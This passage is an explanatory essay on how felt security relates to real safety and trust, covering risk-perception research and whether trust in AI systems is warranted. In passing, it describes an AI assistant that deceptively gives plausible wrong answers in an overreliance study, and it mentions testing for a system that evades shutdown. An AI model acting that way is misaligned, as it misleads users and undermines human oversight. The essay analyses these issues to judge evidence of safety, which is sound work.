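social risk = severity × frequency × operator's responsibility

The first two terms give the ordinary engineering risk. The third reflects how much people would blame the railway. Inutsuka compared a collision caused by a faulty control system with a derailment caused by a landslide in heavy rain. Even if both had the same engineering risk and cost the same to prevent, he expected most people to want the control system fixed first, because the company could have prevented the fault but can't control the rain.

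Suppose the engineering risk is 10 in each case, and responsibility is 0.8 for the collision and 0.3 for the landslide. The social risks are then 8 and 3. Inutsuka thought that reducing social risk would increase anshin. Inutsuka hoped to estimate responsibility by asking people where the cause of an accident lay and whether anyone could have controlled it. Their answers could change over time. For example, if landslide sensors became cheap, people would start to blame a railway that had not installed them.

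Unlike a single trust score, this formula reflects that a passenger can trust a company about landslides and distrust it about signals. However, it could also draw money away from the larger danger. If the landslide's engineering risk were 20, its social risk would be only 6, so the collision would still rank higher even though the landslide was expected to do twice as much harm.

### Crime, the police and the power companies

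In the 2000 survey of 33 countries, burglary was rare in Japan but fear of it was common. The Science Council's 2005 report connects this with low confidence in the police. Fewer than 60% of Japanese respondents thought the police were doing a good job of preventing crime, compared with nearly 90% of Americans.

The council explained that the state in effect promises its citizens a certain level of safety, and that a promise reassures people only if they trust whoever makes it. It made the same point about nuclear power. In a 2002 poll, 73% of respondents agreed, at least somewhat, that the government and the power companies were not telling the truth about nuclear safety. People who believed this would have little reason to feel reassured by another official statement, even an accurate one.

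The crime figures fit the idea that people still worry when they are safe but have little trust, but they don't establish it. Fear may lower people's confidence in the police, rather than low confidence causing fear, and heavy news coverage of violent crime could cause both. A better test would use data from all 33 countries to see whether, among countries with similar burglary rates, people worry less where they trust the police more.

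The same survey suggests that a government might try to raise felt security directly through harsher punishment. In Japan, 48.1% of respondents supported harsher punishment to prevent youth crime, the highest share in the survey, compared with 14.3% in the United States and 10.2% in Portugal. The council suspected that harsher punishment makes people feel more secure but left open whether it makes them safer.

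### A law or a teaching device?

None of these surveys tested whether felt security equals safety multiplied by trust. The council assumed the formula at the start of its work in order to organise the discussion, and by 2023 it had given up the multiplication. Its newer version is:

felt security = f(safety, trust)

Here f can be any function that rises when either safety or trust rises. A product satisfies this condition as long as neither number is zero, but so does a simple average, and the two can give very different results:

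| Safety | Trust | Product | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

People feel nearly three times as secure about the second system as about the first if the product is right, and equally secure about both if the average is right. Researchers could choose between the two functions by measuring safety, trust and felt security separately for many systems. They might find that no single function fits everyone. The 2023 opinion cites work on flood risk in which some people worried more about how likely a flood was, and others about how deep the water would be.

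Even the looser version assumes that felt security rises with safety when trust stays the same. This is doubtful if "safety" means the real condition of the system. If a developer secretly halved or doubled a chatbot's error rate, users who saw no difference would have no reason to feel more or less secure.

The formula is more believable if "safety" means how safe people think the system is, but multiplying that by trust counts trust twice. Few people can inspect a reactor or an AI model, so their idea of its safety already depends on whom they trust. Felt security would also have no fixed connection to the system's real safety. Users who rate a chatbot's safety at 0.9 and their trust in its maker at 0.9 would have a felt security of 0.81, whatever the chatbot's error rate.

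The multiplication is therefore a teaching device for engineers, a reminder that a safe product probably won't reassure people who distrust its maker. Engineers can't use it to predict how much an improvement will reassure users, and nobody should conclude from it that a system is safe because its users feel secure.

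## Perceived risk and what makes a technology frightening

People accept some hazards, such as cars, but worry about others, such as food additives, and distrust of an operator doesn't explain the difference. In the 1970s, psychologists in Oregon began to study such differences by asking people to rate many hazards on the same scales. Researchers still use this approach, called the psychometric paradigm, to measure perceived risk, and now apply it to AI.

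### From ratings to dread and unknown risk

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour. He assumed that society had already found, by trial and error, roughly the right balance between each technology's risks and benefits. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people directly instead. Their 76 respondents were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. The survey covered 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power.

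The method has five steps:

1. Respondents judge how risky each item is, or how beneficial. The lowest item gets 10, and one that seems twice as risky gets 20.
2. They decide whether each risk is acceptable as it stands. If not, they estimate how many times safer the item would have to be.
3. They rate every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales, such as how new the risk is and how far people can control it.
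4. The researchers average the answers, which leaves one number for each item on each scale.
5. They use factor analysis, as in the surveys of anshin, to look for a few factors behind the nine scales.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in August 2013 with 75 Americans whom they recruited online. Their averages for three of the items were:

| Scale (7 is the extreme named) | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | X-rays |
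| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Involuntary | 5.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Delayed effects | 4.4 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Unknown to science | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Controllable | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Old and familiar | 3.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Kills many at once | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Dreaded | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Fatal if it goes wrong | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

Nuclear power and X-rays both involve radiation, but people dread only one of them.

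The factor analysis reduced the nine scales to two factors, which accounted for 84% of the variation in the average ratings. Hazards high in *dread risk* cause a gut reaction of dread, can kill many people at once, are likely to be fatal and are hard to control. Hazards high in *unknown risk* are new and have delayed effects, and neither scientists nor the people exposed understand them well. X-rays score fairly high on unknown risk but low on dread.

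### Laypeople and experts on nuclear power

Slovic's *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 review in *Science*, compared how four groups ranked 30 items by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power the riskiest. Members of a business club put it eighth. Risk experts put it 20th, below swimming and bicycles, and put motor vehicles first. There were only 15 experts, but the gap is too wide for one or two unusual answers to explain.

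The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each item kills in a year. League members and students both estimated that nuclear power would kill the fewest people of all 30 items in an average year, so ignorance of the death tolls doesn't explain why the public ranked it so differently. They feared an exceptionally deadly year. In the 1978 ratings, nuclear power was at or near the bad end of every scale.

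Experts and laypeople were therefore partly answering different questions. An expert who judges risk by average deaths gives no extra weight to a catastrophe, but many laypeople do, and people who use a risk matrix may too. Laypeople may also have overestimated how likely a catastrophe was, and a ranking can't separate that mistake from a different view of what matters.

Slovic added that an accident can cause alarm far out of proportion to its harm, because people treat it as a sign of what else could go wrong. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths, but it led to stricter rules and higher costs for the whole nuclear industry. A train crash that kills dozens may have less effect, because people think they already know how trains can fail. By this reasoning, a small failure of an unfamiliar AI system could cause more alarm than a large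 failure of an ordinary program.

### What changed by 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents ranked the 30 items in much the same order as the League members had. The rank correlation was 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit, where 1 would mean an identical order. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking still ranked among the riskiest. On unknown risk, nuclear power had fallen from an extreme position to tenth, but people still dreaded it.

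Unknown risk also accounted for less of the variation, falling from 59% in 1978 to 47% in 2013, while dread's share rose from 21% to 37%. The samples were too small for a firm comparison, and the online respondents were more varied than the League members.

Items high in dread seemed riskier to people, as expected, but items high in unknown risk seemed less risky. Guns, cigarettes and burning buildings, for example, frighten people who understand them well. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to calm people by making a technology familiar.

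The results for the individual scales were more confusing. When Fox-Glassman and Weber adjusted for the other scales, newer items seemed riskier, but so did items that people could control and items whose risks they knew. These separate effects are unreliable because the nine scales overlap heavily and there were only 30 items, so they are weak evidence that giving people control makes a hazard seem worse.

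The League members had wanted bigger reductions in risk for the items they thought riskiest, but the 2013 respondents showed no such pattern. In the published averages, one group wanted skiing to be 12 times safer but accepted smoking as it was. That suggests a labelling mistake, so the lack of a pattern in 2013 deserves little weight.

### The affect heuristic

People who use the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut based on whether something feels good or bad, judge a technology's risks partly by how much they like it. They therefore see a technology they like as both more beneficial and less risky.

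In practice, risk and benefit often go together. Strong medicines tend to have strong side effects, and people rarely keep using something that is both dangerous and useless. Yet Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that people usually rated a technology as safer when they considered it useful.

This pattern alone doesn't prove that feelings are responsible, because someone who believes a chatbot is accurate has good reason to think it both more useful and less risky. Experiments by Melissa Finucane and colleagues, reported in 2000, provide better evidence. Telling people only about a technology's benefits often lowered their estimates of its risks. Time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, strengthened the link between the two judgements. An advertisement in which an AI assistant saves a parent an hour a day could therefore make the assistant seem safer without giving any information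 about its errors.

Neither the 1978 study nor the 2013 one found that more beneficial items seemed less risky. In both, one group judged the benefits and another judged the risks. The heuristic may apply mainly when the same person judges both, since their general opinion of a technology would then affect both answers.

### Losing trust faster than gaining it

For a 1993 paper, Slovic asked 103 students how various news stories about a nearby nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. The only good news that had a large effect was that a local advisory board had the power to close the plant.

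Slovic's explanation was partly that bad events, such as an accident or a lie, are definite and noticeable, while good management mostly produces uneventful days. People also tend to believe bad news more readily than good news. And those who distrust an organisation avoid dealing with it, so they have fewer chances to discover they were wrong.

The asymmetry can be reasonable, even though it may look like a bias. Suppose that in any given year a newspaper exposes a cover-up at 1% of honest companies and 10% of dishonest ones. One exposure multiplies the odds that a company is dishonest by 10. A year without an exposure happens to 99% of honest companies and 90% of dishonest ones, so it multiplies the odds that the company is honest by only 1.1. The company would need about 24 clean years to make up for one exposure, since 1.1 to the 24th power is roughly 10.

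The same calculation may explain why the advisory board was so effective, since a plant with something to hide would be unlikely to let its neighbours shut it down. But the students were reacting to imagined stories about a technology many people already feared, so their responses don't establish how fast an AI company would lose trust in practice.

### Changing an AI product's ratings

A developer could try to lower an AI product's perceived risk on each of the nine scales. Some changes would also reduce harm, and others would only make the product less frightening. The examples below concern an imaginary assistant that answers email and pays bills.

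| Scale | Change that could lower perceived risk | Would it change the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntariness | Leave the assistant off until the user turns it on | Only for people who leave it off |
| Delay | Send an alert as soon as a payment goes out | Yes, if the user can still cancel the payment |
| Knowledge among users | List the mistakes it tends to make | Yes, if users then check for them |
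| Scientific knowledge | Publish research on how it fails | Only if someone uses the research |
| Control | Add an off switch that nobody uses | No |
| Newness | Put a familiar brand name on it | No |
| Catastrophic potential | Update a few customers at a time, stopping if errors appear | Yes, because a fault reaches fewer people |
| Dread | Give it a gentle voice and a cheerful icon | No |
| Severity | Require approval for payments over $50 | Yes, if the user reads before approving |

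The off switch would reduce harm if users could notice a bad payment and press the switch in time. If they can't, the switch gives them a sense of control, but the system behaves exactly as before. The familiar brand is harder to justify as a safety measure because the name doesn't change the software, though a company's reputation can be some evidence of how carefully it tests its products.

These effects are plausible but unproven, because the psychometric studies compared different hazards, such as skiing and surgery, not two versions of the same product. A list of likely mistakes could easily alarm users who had not known that the assistant made any, which gives a developer who wants to reassure them a reason to choose the cheerful icon instead.

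### Where AI falls on the scales

Generative AI, which produces text, images and video, scores high on unknown risk. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in information technology (IT). The workers rated seven digital hazards from 1 to 7 for overall risk and on nine scales much like the original ones. Averages for four of the hazards were:

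| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of passwords and similar data | 6.3 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Malware | 6.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Generative AI | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Internet browsing | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Workers rated generative AI as the least known of the seven hazards, but they rated only internet browsing as less risky overall. Those who rated AI as more unknown did not rate it as riskier (the correlation was −0.05), but those who dreaded it more did (0.47). This fits the 2013 result, in which dread made items seem riskier but unfamiliarity did not.

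The comparison is slightly uneven because malware and password theft are harmful by definition, whereas people choose to use AI and to browse because doing so is useful. A question about "AI that steals your password" would probably have produced a much higher score.

The workers also thought they were less at risk from digital threats than other people of their age and skill, and IT workers believed this more strongly than the rest. Similarly, Communications of the ACM describes a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults in which 62% expected AI to have a major impact on workers within 20 years, but only 28% expected it to have one on them personally.

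### Experts and the public on AI

The public usually sees more risk in AI than AI experts do. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues reported Pew surveys from 2024 in which 43% of American adults expected AI to harm them and 24% expected it to benefit them, with the rest unsure. Among AI experts, 15% expected harm and 76% expected benefit.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, looked at the reasons for such gaps. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things AI might do, from creating jobs to regarding humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 of these scenarios on six-point scales for likelihood, risk, usefulness and desirability. The final paper appeared in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

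Experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did, and they also gave risk less weight. In the public's judgements of whether a scenario was good or bad, risk counted half as much as benefit, while for experts it counted only a third as much. The two groups could therefore agree on a scenario's risks and benefits and still disagree about whether it was good. If both gave a scenario 2 points for benefit and 5 for risk, measured from a neutral point, the public's overall score would be 2 − 5/2, or −0.5, and the experts' would be 2 − 5/3, or about +0.3.

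*Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) reports that both groups saw the scenarios they thought riskier as less useful, as the affect heuristic predicts. Experts therefore seem to use the heuristic too. The academics' careers in the field may make them like AI more, though their knowledge could equally explain their confidence.

The apparent risk of AI depends heavily on which experts a researcher asks. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* described a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which suggested that they mostly were not concerned about such a threat. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, used expert forecasters' estimates instead. In Noetel's survey, 94% of Australians expected AI to meet aviation safety standards,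 but the forecasts implied a risk 4,000 times higher than those standards allow. Noetel compared this to five large airliners crashing every day. AI does not cause deaths at that rate now, but if the forecasts are right, the public is worried too little.

### Extinction, jobs and learning more

Human extinction would score as high as possible on the scales for catastrophe and severity, yet people say they worry more about ordinary harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to DIZH, a Zurich research programme, participants were more concerned about job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity. Reading dramatic warnings of disaster did not reduce their concern about those present-day problems.

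*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) gave people scenarios in which they might use generative AI and asked what could go wrong. Participants thought most of the harms they described were likely to happen in a similar real situation, but rated injury and death as less likely than other harms. The nine scales contain no direct question about probability, so a hazard can be rated very frightening even if people spend little time worrying about it because they don't expect it to happen.

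Learning more doesn't necessarily reassure people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) followed 89 people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard. Their average estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe rose by 6 percentage points. Of the 35 who changed their answers, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. People new to the topic tended to change their estimates most.

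The study had no control group of people who didn't attend the event, and people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk may be unusually open to the arguments. A talk by speakers who dismissed the danger might also have lowered the estimates. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that AI frightens people because it is unfamiliar and that education will remove the fear. Brauner and colleagues cite similar work in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI.

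### Averages and individuals

Critics of the psychometric method object that averaging people's answers makes its results look much stronger than they are. Suppose average dread predicts each hazard's average perceived risk exactly, and personal disagreements have four times the variance of those averages. Dread then accounts for 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variation in individual answers. Averaging the answers of 75 people reduces the variance from disagreement from 4 to 4/75, or about 0.05. Dread now appears to account for 1/(1 + 0.05), or 95%, of the variation in the averaged answers.

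The real studies show this kind of difference. In the 2013 survey, the two factors accounted for about 60% of the variation in average perceived risk across the 30 items. Among the Italian workers, individual dread ratings accounted for only 22% (0.47 squared) of the variation in perceived risk for generative AI, and 7% for sharing information on social media.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg makes this one of his main complaints in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*. He also argues that the many successful replications prove little, because nearly all of them used the same misleading method. If a bathroom scale always adds two kilograms, weighing yourself ten times won't reveal the error.

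Defenders can reply that averages help explain why people in general fear nuclear power more than X-rays, which doesn't require predicting how any one person feels. But a developer who wants to know which users will trust a chatbot too much needs each person's answers.

Averages can also hide groups of people with opposite views. If half the public is terrified and half is indifferent, the average response is mild concern, even though nobody feels that way. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) makes this criticism of most AI surveys.

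Carbone and colleagues divided the workers they studied into four groups. The largest, with 97 people, had little dread of digital hazards, while another, with 76, found them both frightening and obscure. The groups were only loosely separated, with an average score of 0.10 on a measure where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means clearly distinct ones. Still, generative AI was the least known hazard in all four, so that result doesn't depend on how the researchers divided the workers.

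### Why two factors?

The number of factors depends partly on what the researchers ask. In *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005) studied hazards to the natural world, using 39 attributes instead of nine scales. Their factor analysis of averaged ratings from 125 laypeople produced six factors, including effects on humans and benefits to humans. A study of AI that asked people about privacy, fairness or loss of skills might also find factors besides dread and unknown risk.

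*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) looked for factors separately for each risk and found that dread and unknown risk held up fairly well. Catastrophic, dreaded and fatal consequences consistently went together, as did being unknown to the public and to scientists. But for half of the risks, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. Giving users an off switch may therefore make them feel more in control without changing how much they dread the product.

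Another criticism is that fear depends on the person's values as well as the hazard. People with egalitarian views tend to rate industrial risks higher than people who favour hierarchy or free markets. In an experiment that Dan Kahan and colleagues published in 2009, Americans who read a balanced account of nanotechnology's risks and benefits disagreed about it along these lines, while those who read nothing about it did not. The same facts about AI could reassure one group and alarm another.

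Cultural differences don't refute the psychometric results, because researchers can measure a person's worldview and their dread of a hazard in the same survey. But these differences make it harder to tell what causes what. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) identified familiarity, trust and privacy as important influences on the perceived risk of AI, but found little systematic research on how people form these perceptions.

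### Fear as a sign of real values

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, defended lay judgements as reasonable, and richer than experts' because they include more than expected deaths. Several of the scales support this view. Involuntary risks raise the question of consent. Later psychometric studies also covered whether the people who bear a risk are the ones who benefit, which is a question of fairness. Newness is a rough guide to uncertainty, since people have had less time to find a new technology's faults.

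This defence works better for some ratings than others. An employee who objects to compulsory AI monitoring at work has a complaint about consent that a lower error rate wouldn't resolve. Another employee might stop worrying because the software has a familiar logo, without having learned anything about consent or errors. Researchers can't distinguish these reasons using a survey that records only how worried people are. Whether governments should respond to fear that has no basis in concerns like consent or errors is a separate question.

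## How to tell whether reassurance is warranted

Judging whether reassurance is warranted involves examining both the system and the reason for the feeling. An employee who stops worrying about software because it has a familiar logo has a poor reason to feel secure, even if the software is excellent.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill separates trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of whoever they trust. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill pointed out that people often misplace both trust and mistrust. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and left their children at risk of measles. More trust would have helped the children but increased the investors' losses. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill therefore aims to increase trust only in the trustworthy.

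In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues apply the distinction between warranted and unwarranted trust to AI. They call a model trustworthy if it can keep to a stated "contract", such as giving correct doses. A user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If users trust a chatbot because of its attractive interface, their trust is unwarranted, because it wouldn't change if the chatbot's answers got worse.

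### Matching trust to capability

People can trust a system too much or too little for what it can do. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) use the word "calibration" for how well a person's trust matches the system's abilities. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system too much, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them, though the controllers could have helped.

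Reassurance can be unwarranted even when users' trust is well calibrated on average. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions about adult doses correctly but only 50% of those about children's doses, and three-quarters of the questions concern adults. Overall, it is right 80% of the time. A user who expects every answer to have an 80% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated on average but trusts the chatbot far too much on children's doses.

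The chatbot user's trust is low in what Lee and See call specificity and resolution. Trust has high specificity if it differs between a system's functions or changes with the situation. It has high resolution if large differences in capability produce large differences in trust.

Trust can be calibrated without being warranted. Someone who picks a level of trust at random may happen to match the system's capability, but that trust is unwarranted because the capability didn't cause it.

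### Two things a reassuring measure can do

A reassuring measure can make a system less harmful, or give people the information to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. O'Neill sees the same two purposes in auditing, which gives institutions a reason to behave well and gives the public evidence about whom to trust. O'Neill thinks some forms of accountability fail at both.

A company that makes a medical chatbot could take any of these measures:

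| Measure | Does it lower the risk? | Does it inform users? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix dose errors without telling anyone | Yes | No |
| Publish error rates for each type of question | Only if someone acts on them | Yes |
| Let outsiders test it, fix the faults they find and publish the results | Yes | Yes |
| Add "Your safety is our priority" to every answer | No | No |

The last measure does neither, but it may still make users more confident.

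### The likelihood-ratio test

A sign of safety is informative only if safe systems have it more often than unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = chance of the sign if the system is safe ÷ chance of the sign if it is unsafe

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 systems on the market are safe. A buyer who knows nothing else should be 80% confident that a given system is safe. Two certifiers each approve 95% of the safe systems, but the lax one also approves 90% of the unsafe systems, while the strict one approves 20%.

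| | Lax certifier | Strict certifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe systems approved | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe systems approved | 180 | 40 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.06 | 4.75 |
| Chance that an approved system is safe | 81% | 95% |
| Chance that a rejected system is safe | 67% | 20% |

The same results follow from multiplying odds. The buyer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the system is safe. The strict certificate multiplies them by 4.75, which gives 19 to 1, or 95%. The lax certificate raises them only to about 4.2 to 1, or 81%, so a buyer whose confidence rises from 80% to 95% after seeing it is overconfident by about 14 points.

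Whether a sign is reassuring depends on how common it is among safe systems as well as unsafe ones. If an award goes to 5% of each, an unsafe system probably wouldn't have it, but a safe system probably wouldn't either. The ratio of the two rates is 1, so the award should not change anyone's mind about whether a system is safe.

Information alone can't make rational buyers more confident on average. The strict certifier raises their confidence to 95% for 800 systems and lowers it to 20% for the other 200, so the average stays at 80%. If a labelling scheme makes people more confident in nearly every product, the products have improved, people were too worried before, or some of the new confidence is unwarranted.

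Even a lax certifier can lead developers to improve their products. If preparing for the certificate led them to repair half of the unsafe systems, 900 would be safe, and an approved system would have about a 90% chance of being safe. Nearly all of that gain would come from the repairs.

Developers can also weaken a strict test by repeating it and reporting only a pass. O'Neill notes that untrustworthy people must hide their untrustworthiness, so they have a reason to copy any sign that others rely on. If an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten. The strict test is then about as uninformative as the lax one.

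### Is a polished interface evidence?

The likelihood ratio and the causal definition of warranted trust can give different answers about an attractive interface. Jacovi and colleagues observe that good interfaces and good models tend to go together, because a large budget pays for both. If 60% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones have an attractive interface, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a buyer who was 80% confident that a system was safe should become about 86% confident after seeing its attractive interface. Under the causal definition, however, that trust would be unwarranted, because breaking the model would leave the interface just as attractive.

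The ratio compares many systems, while the causal definition concerns a change to one of them. A buyer choosing between unfamiliar products can reasonably give polish a little weight. But once developers learn that buyers do this, those with unsafe systems will polish them too, and the ratio will fall towards 1. Existing users also can't use the ratio to tell whether an update has made the model worse. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) lists interface design among the cues that can lead people to trust a system more than its reliability justifies.

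### What a study has to measure

To find out whether a measure raises people's confidence more than their safety, researchers need to record both confidence and actual error or harm in the same setting, with and without the measure. Suppose users of a medical chatbot are on average 75% sure of their answers and get 75% right. After the company adds a safety badge, they are 88% sure and get 76% right. If researchers measured only confidence, the badge would look like a success, and if they measured only errors, it would look harmless. They would need both measurements to see that users had become overconfident by 12 percentage points.

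In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about YouTube videos. One group had only the videos, and another also had a helpful AI assistant. A third group's assistant was helpful for two rounds, then gave plausible but wrong answers in the last. Among people who had not watched the relevant part of the video, the helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 percentage points compared with having no AI, and the deceptive assistant lowered it by 29 to 32 points, to about 20%.

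Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 whether people had the helpful assistant, the deceiving one or none. In Lee and See's terms, their confidence had very poor resolution. Still, two accurate rounds had given them some reason to expect a third. People also chose whether to watch, so those who didn't may have differed between the groups. Since 4.5 out of 5 isn't a probability, the result is better evidence that confidence didn't follow accuracy than of exactly how overconfident people were.

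Jacovi and colleagues propose a more direct test of whether trust is warranted:

1. Measure people's trust in a model.
2. Make the model better or worse.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more users' trust changes when a model's trustworthiness changes, the more of that trust is warranted. To test this, users must have something to lose, because asking whether they trust a model with a trivial task doesn't measure trust.

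*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes close to this design, in which different people got a helpful, mixed or unhelpful assistant. When people disagreed with the helpful assistant, it changed their minds 80% of the time in the first trial and 95% in the fourth. The unhelpful assistant's success fell from 56% to 35% as people received feedback. Their trust was therefore partly warranted. But they had not fully learned to discount the unhelpful assistant, which still persuaded 61% of those who disagreed with it in the final trial.

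Researchers also need to know what people would have decided alone. If a doctor and a program agree on a diagnosis, the doctor may have relied on the program or reached the same view independently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people rely on AI advice, 20 of which recorded a decision both before and after the advice. With both decisions, researchers can count how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right resist incorrect advice.

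A user who always follows the AI would score 100% on the first count and 0% on the second. A single accuracy figure could hide this, especially if the AI is usually right. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices, often doing tasks unrelated to their expertise, so their scores may not apply to professionals.

### Why trust surveys can't reveal the gap

Surveys that measure only trust can't show whether that trust is warranted. O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. The poll didn't measure how often either group told the truth. O'Neill also mocks advertisers who make claims like "50,000 biscuit buyers can't be wrong."

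Repeating a survey of users' trust in a chatbot doesn't establish whether that trust is warranted. If trust rises from 60% to 80% after the chatbot is certified, the survey result would be the same whether users had learned something true or trusted a lax certifier.

General questions about trust also don't show how people treat particular systems. Someone who distrusts "AI" may follow a favourite chatbot's every suggestion, just as someone who distrusts bank managers may trust their own. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) reports that much research still relies on a single overall rating of trust.

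Lee and See emphasise that trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. A nurse may distrust a program but have to use it, or trust it but have no time to open it. Surveys can still be useful for finding out whether people feel secure.

### Right for the wrong reason

Suppose a hospital chose an excellent diagnostic program for its soothing voice, and the doctors trusted it for the same reason. As Jacovi and colleagues note of such cases, the program won't fail the doctors even though their trust is unwarranted, so a study that counted only errors would show no problem. But if an update makes the program worse and leaves its voice unchanged, the doctors will trust it as much as before.

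Good reasons can also lead to a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes well-grounded trust, which requires a trustworthy recipient, from justified trust, which sometimes doesn't. Of the 800 systems that the strict certifier approved, 40 are unsafe. The buyers of those 40 are unlucky, but they have a good reason to feel 95% sure that their systems are safe.

### An honest sign that people misread

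The padlock in a web browser's address bar correctly showed that the connection to a website was secure, so outsiders couldn't easily read or alter the data sent over it. But it misled people into thinking the website was honest.

Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States for *It builds trust with the customers* and found that 89% misunderstood the padlock icon. Respondents looked at a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop, and 74% said they would probably continue with an order when the padlock was present, compared with 50% when there was no icon. Among people who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

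The shop in the survey was legitimate, so the extra confidence didn't lead anyone into a mistake. But HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117* quotes Google as saying that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, also displayed the padlock. More than 99% of pages loaded in Chrome used the same kind of secure connection. The padlock's likelihood ratio was therefore very high for "this connection is secure" but close to 1 for "this shop is honest".

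Readers may take a certificate to mean something the certifier didn't write, so we need a likelihood ratio for both claims. If a certifier checks only that an AI company keeps good records, but customers conclude that its chatbot gives safe medical advice, the certificate can be accurate and their reassurance still unwarranted. Longer explanations may not help. O'Neill gives the example of medical consent forms, which can be so complex that patients sign them without understanding them.

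### Catastrophes with no track record

When catastrophes are rare, an uneventful past is almost as likely with an unsafe system as with a safe one, so it is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an unsafe AI system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a safe one has almost none. Ten years without a disaster are nearly certain if the system is safe and about 90% likely if it isn't. Someone who was 80% confident that the system was safe should be only about 82% confident after those ten years, but may feel much safer.

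Researchers can look for earlier warning signs, such as a system that evades shutdown in a test. To judge how informative a pass is, they need to know how likely a dangerous system is to pass. They could estimate this by building deliberately flawed systems and counting how many the test catches, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Suppose safe systems pass 95% of the time and dangerous ones could pass anywhere from 20% to 90% of the time. Someone who was 80% confident that a system was safe should then be between 81% and 95% confident after it passes, and someone who was 50% confident should be between 51% and 83% confident.

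Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibration requires someone to know the right answers, which is often impossible outside well-defined problems. In their example, an AI tool correctly tells a hiker which path is shorter. That path has no trees for shelter, and when a storm arrives, the hiker slips and injures their head. The tool was reliable about length, which was the wrong thing to ask about. A safety test could likewise measure one danger accurately and miss another that causes a catastrophe.

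Outside review can help show whether reassurance is warranted, provided the reviewers would probably object to a bad argument. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report, which suggests that METR does not approve whatever it receives. But one review isn't enough to estimate how often METR would miss a serious flaw.

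The likelihood-ratio test is therefore more useful for identifying empty reassurance about catastrophes than for proving that reassurance is warranted. If every developer, careful or reckless, would promise safety, the promise is uninformative, and we can tell this without knowing how likely a disaster is.

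## Explanations and a reassuring manner

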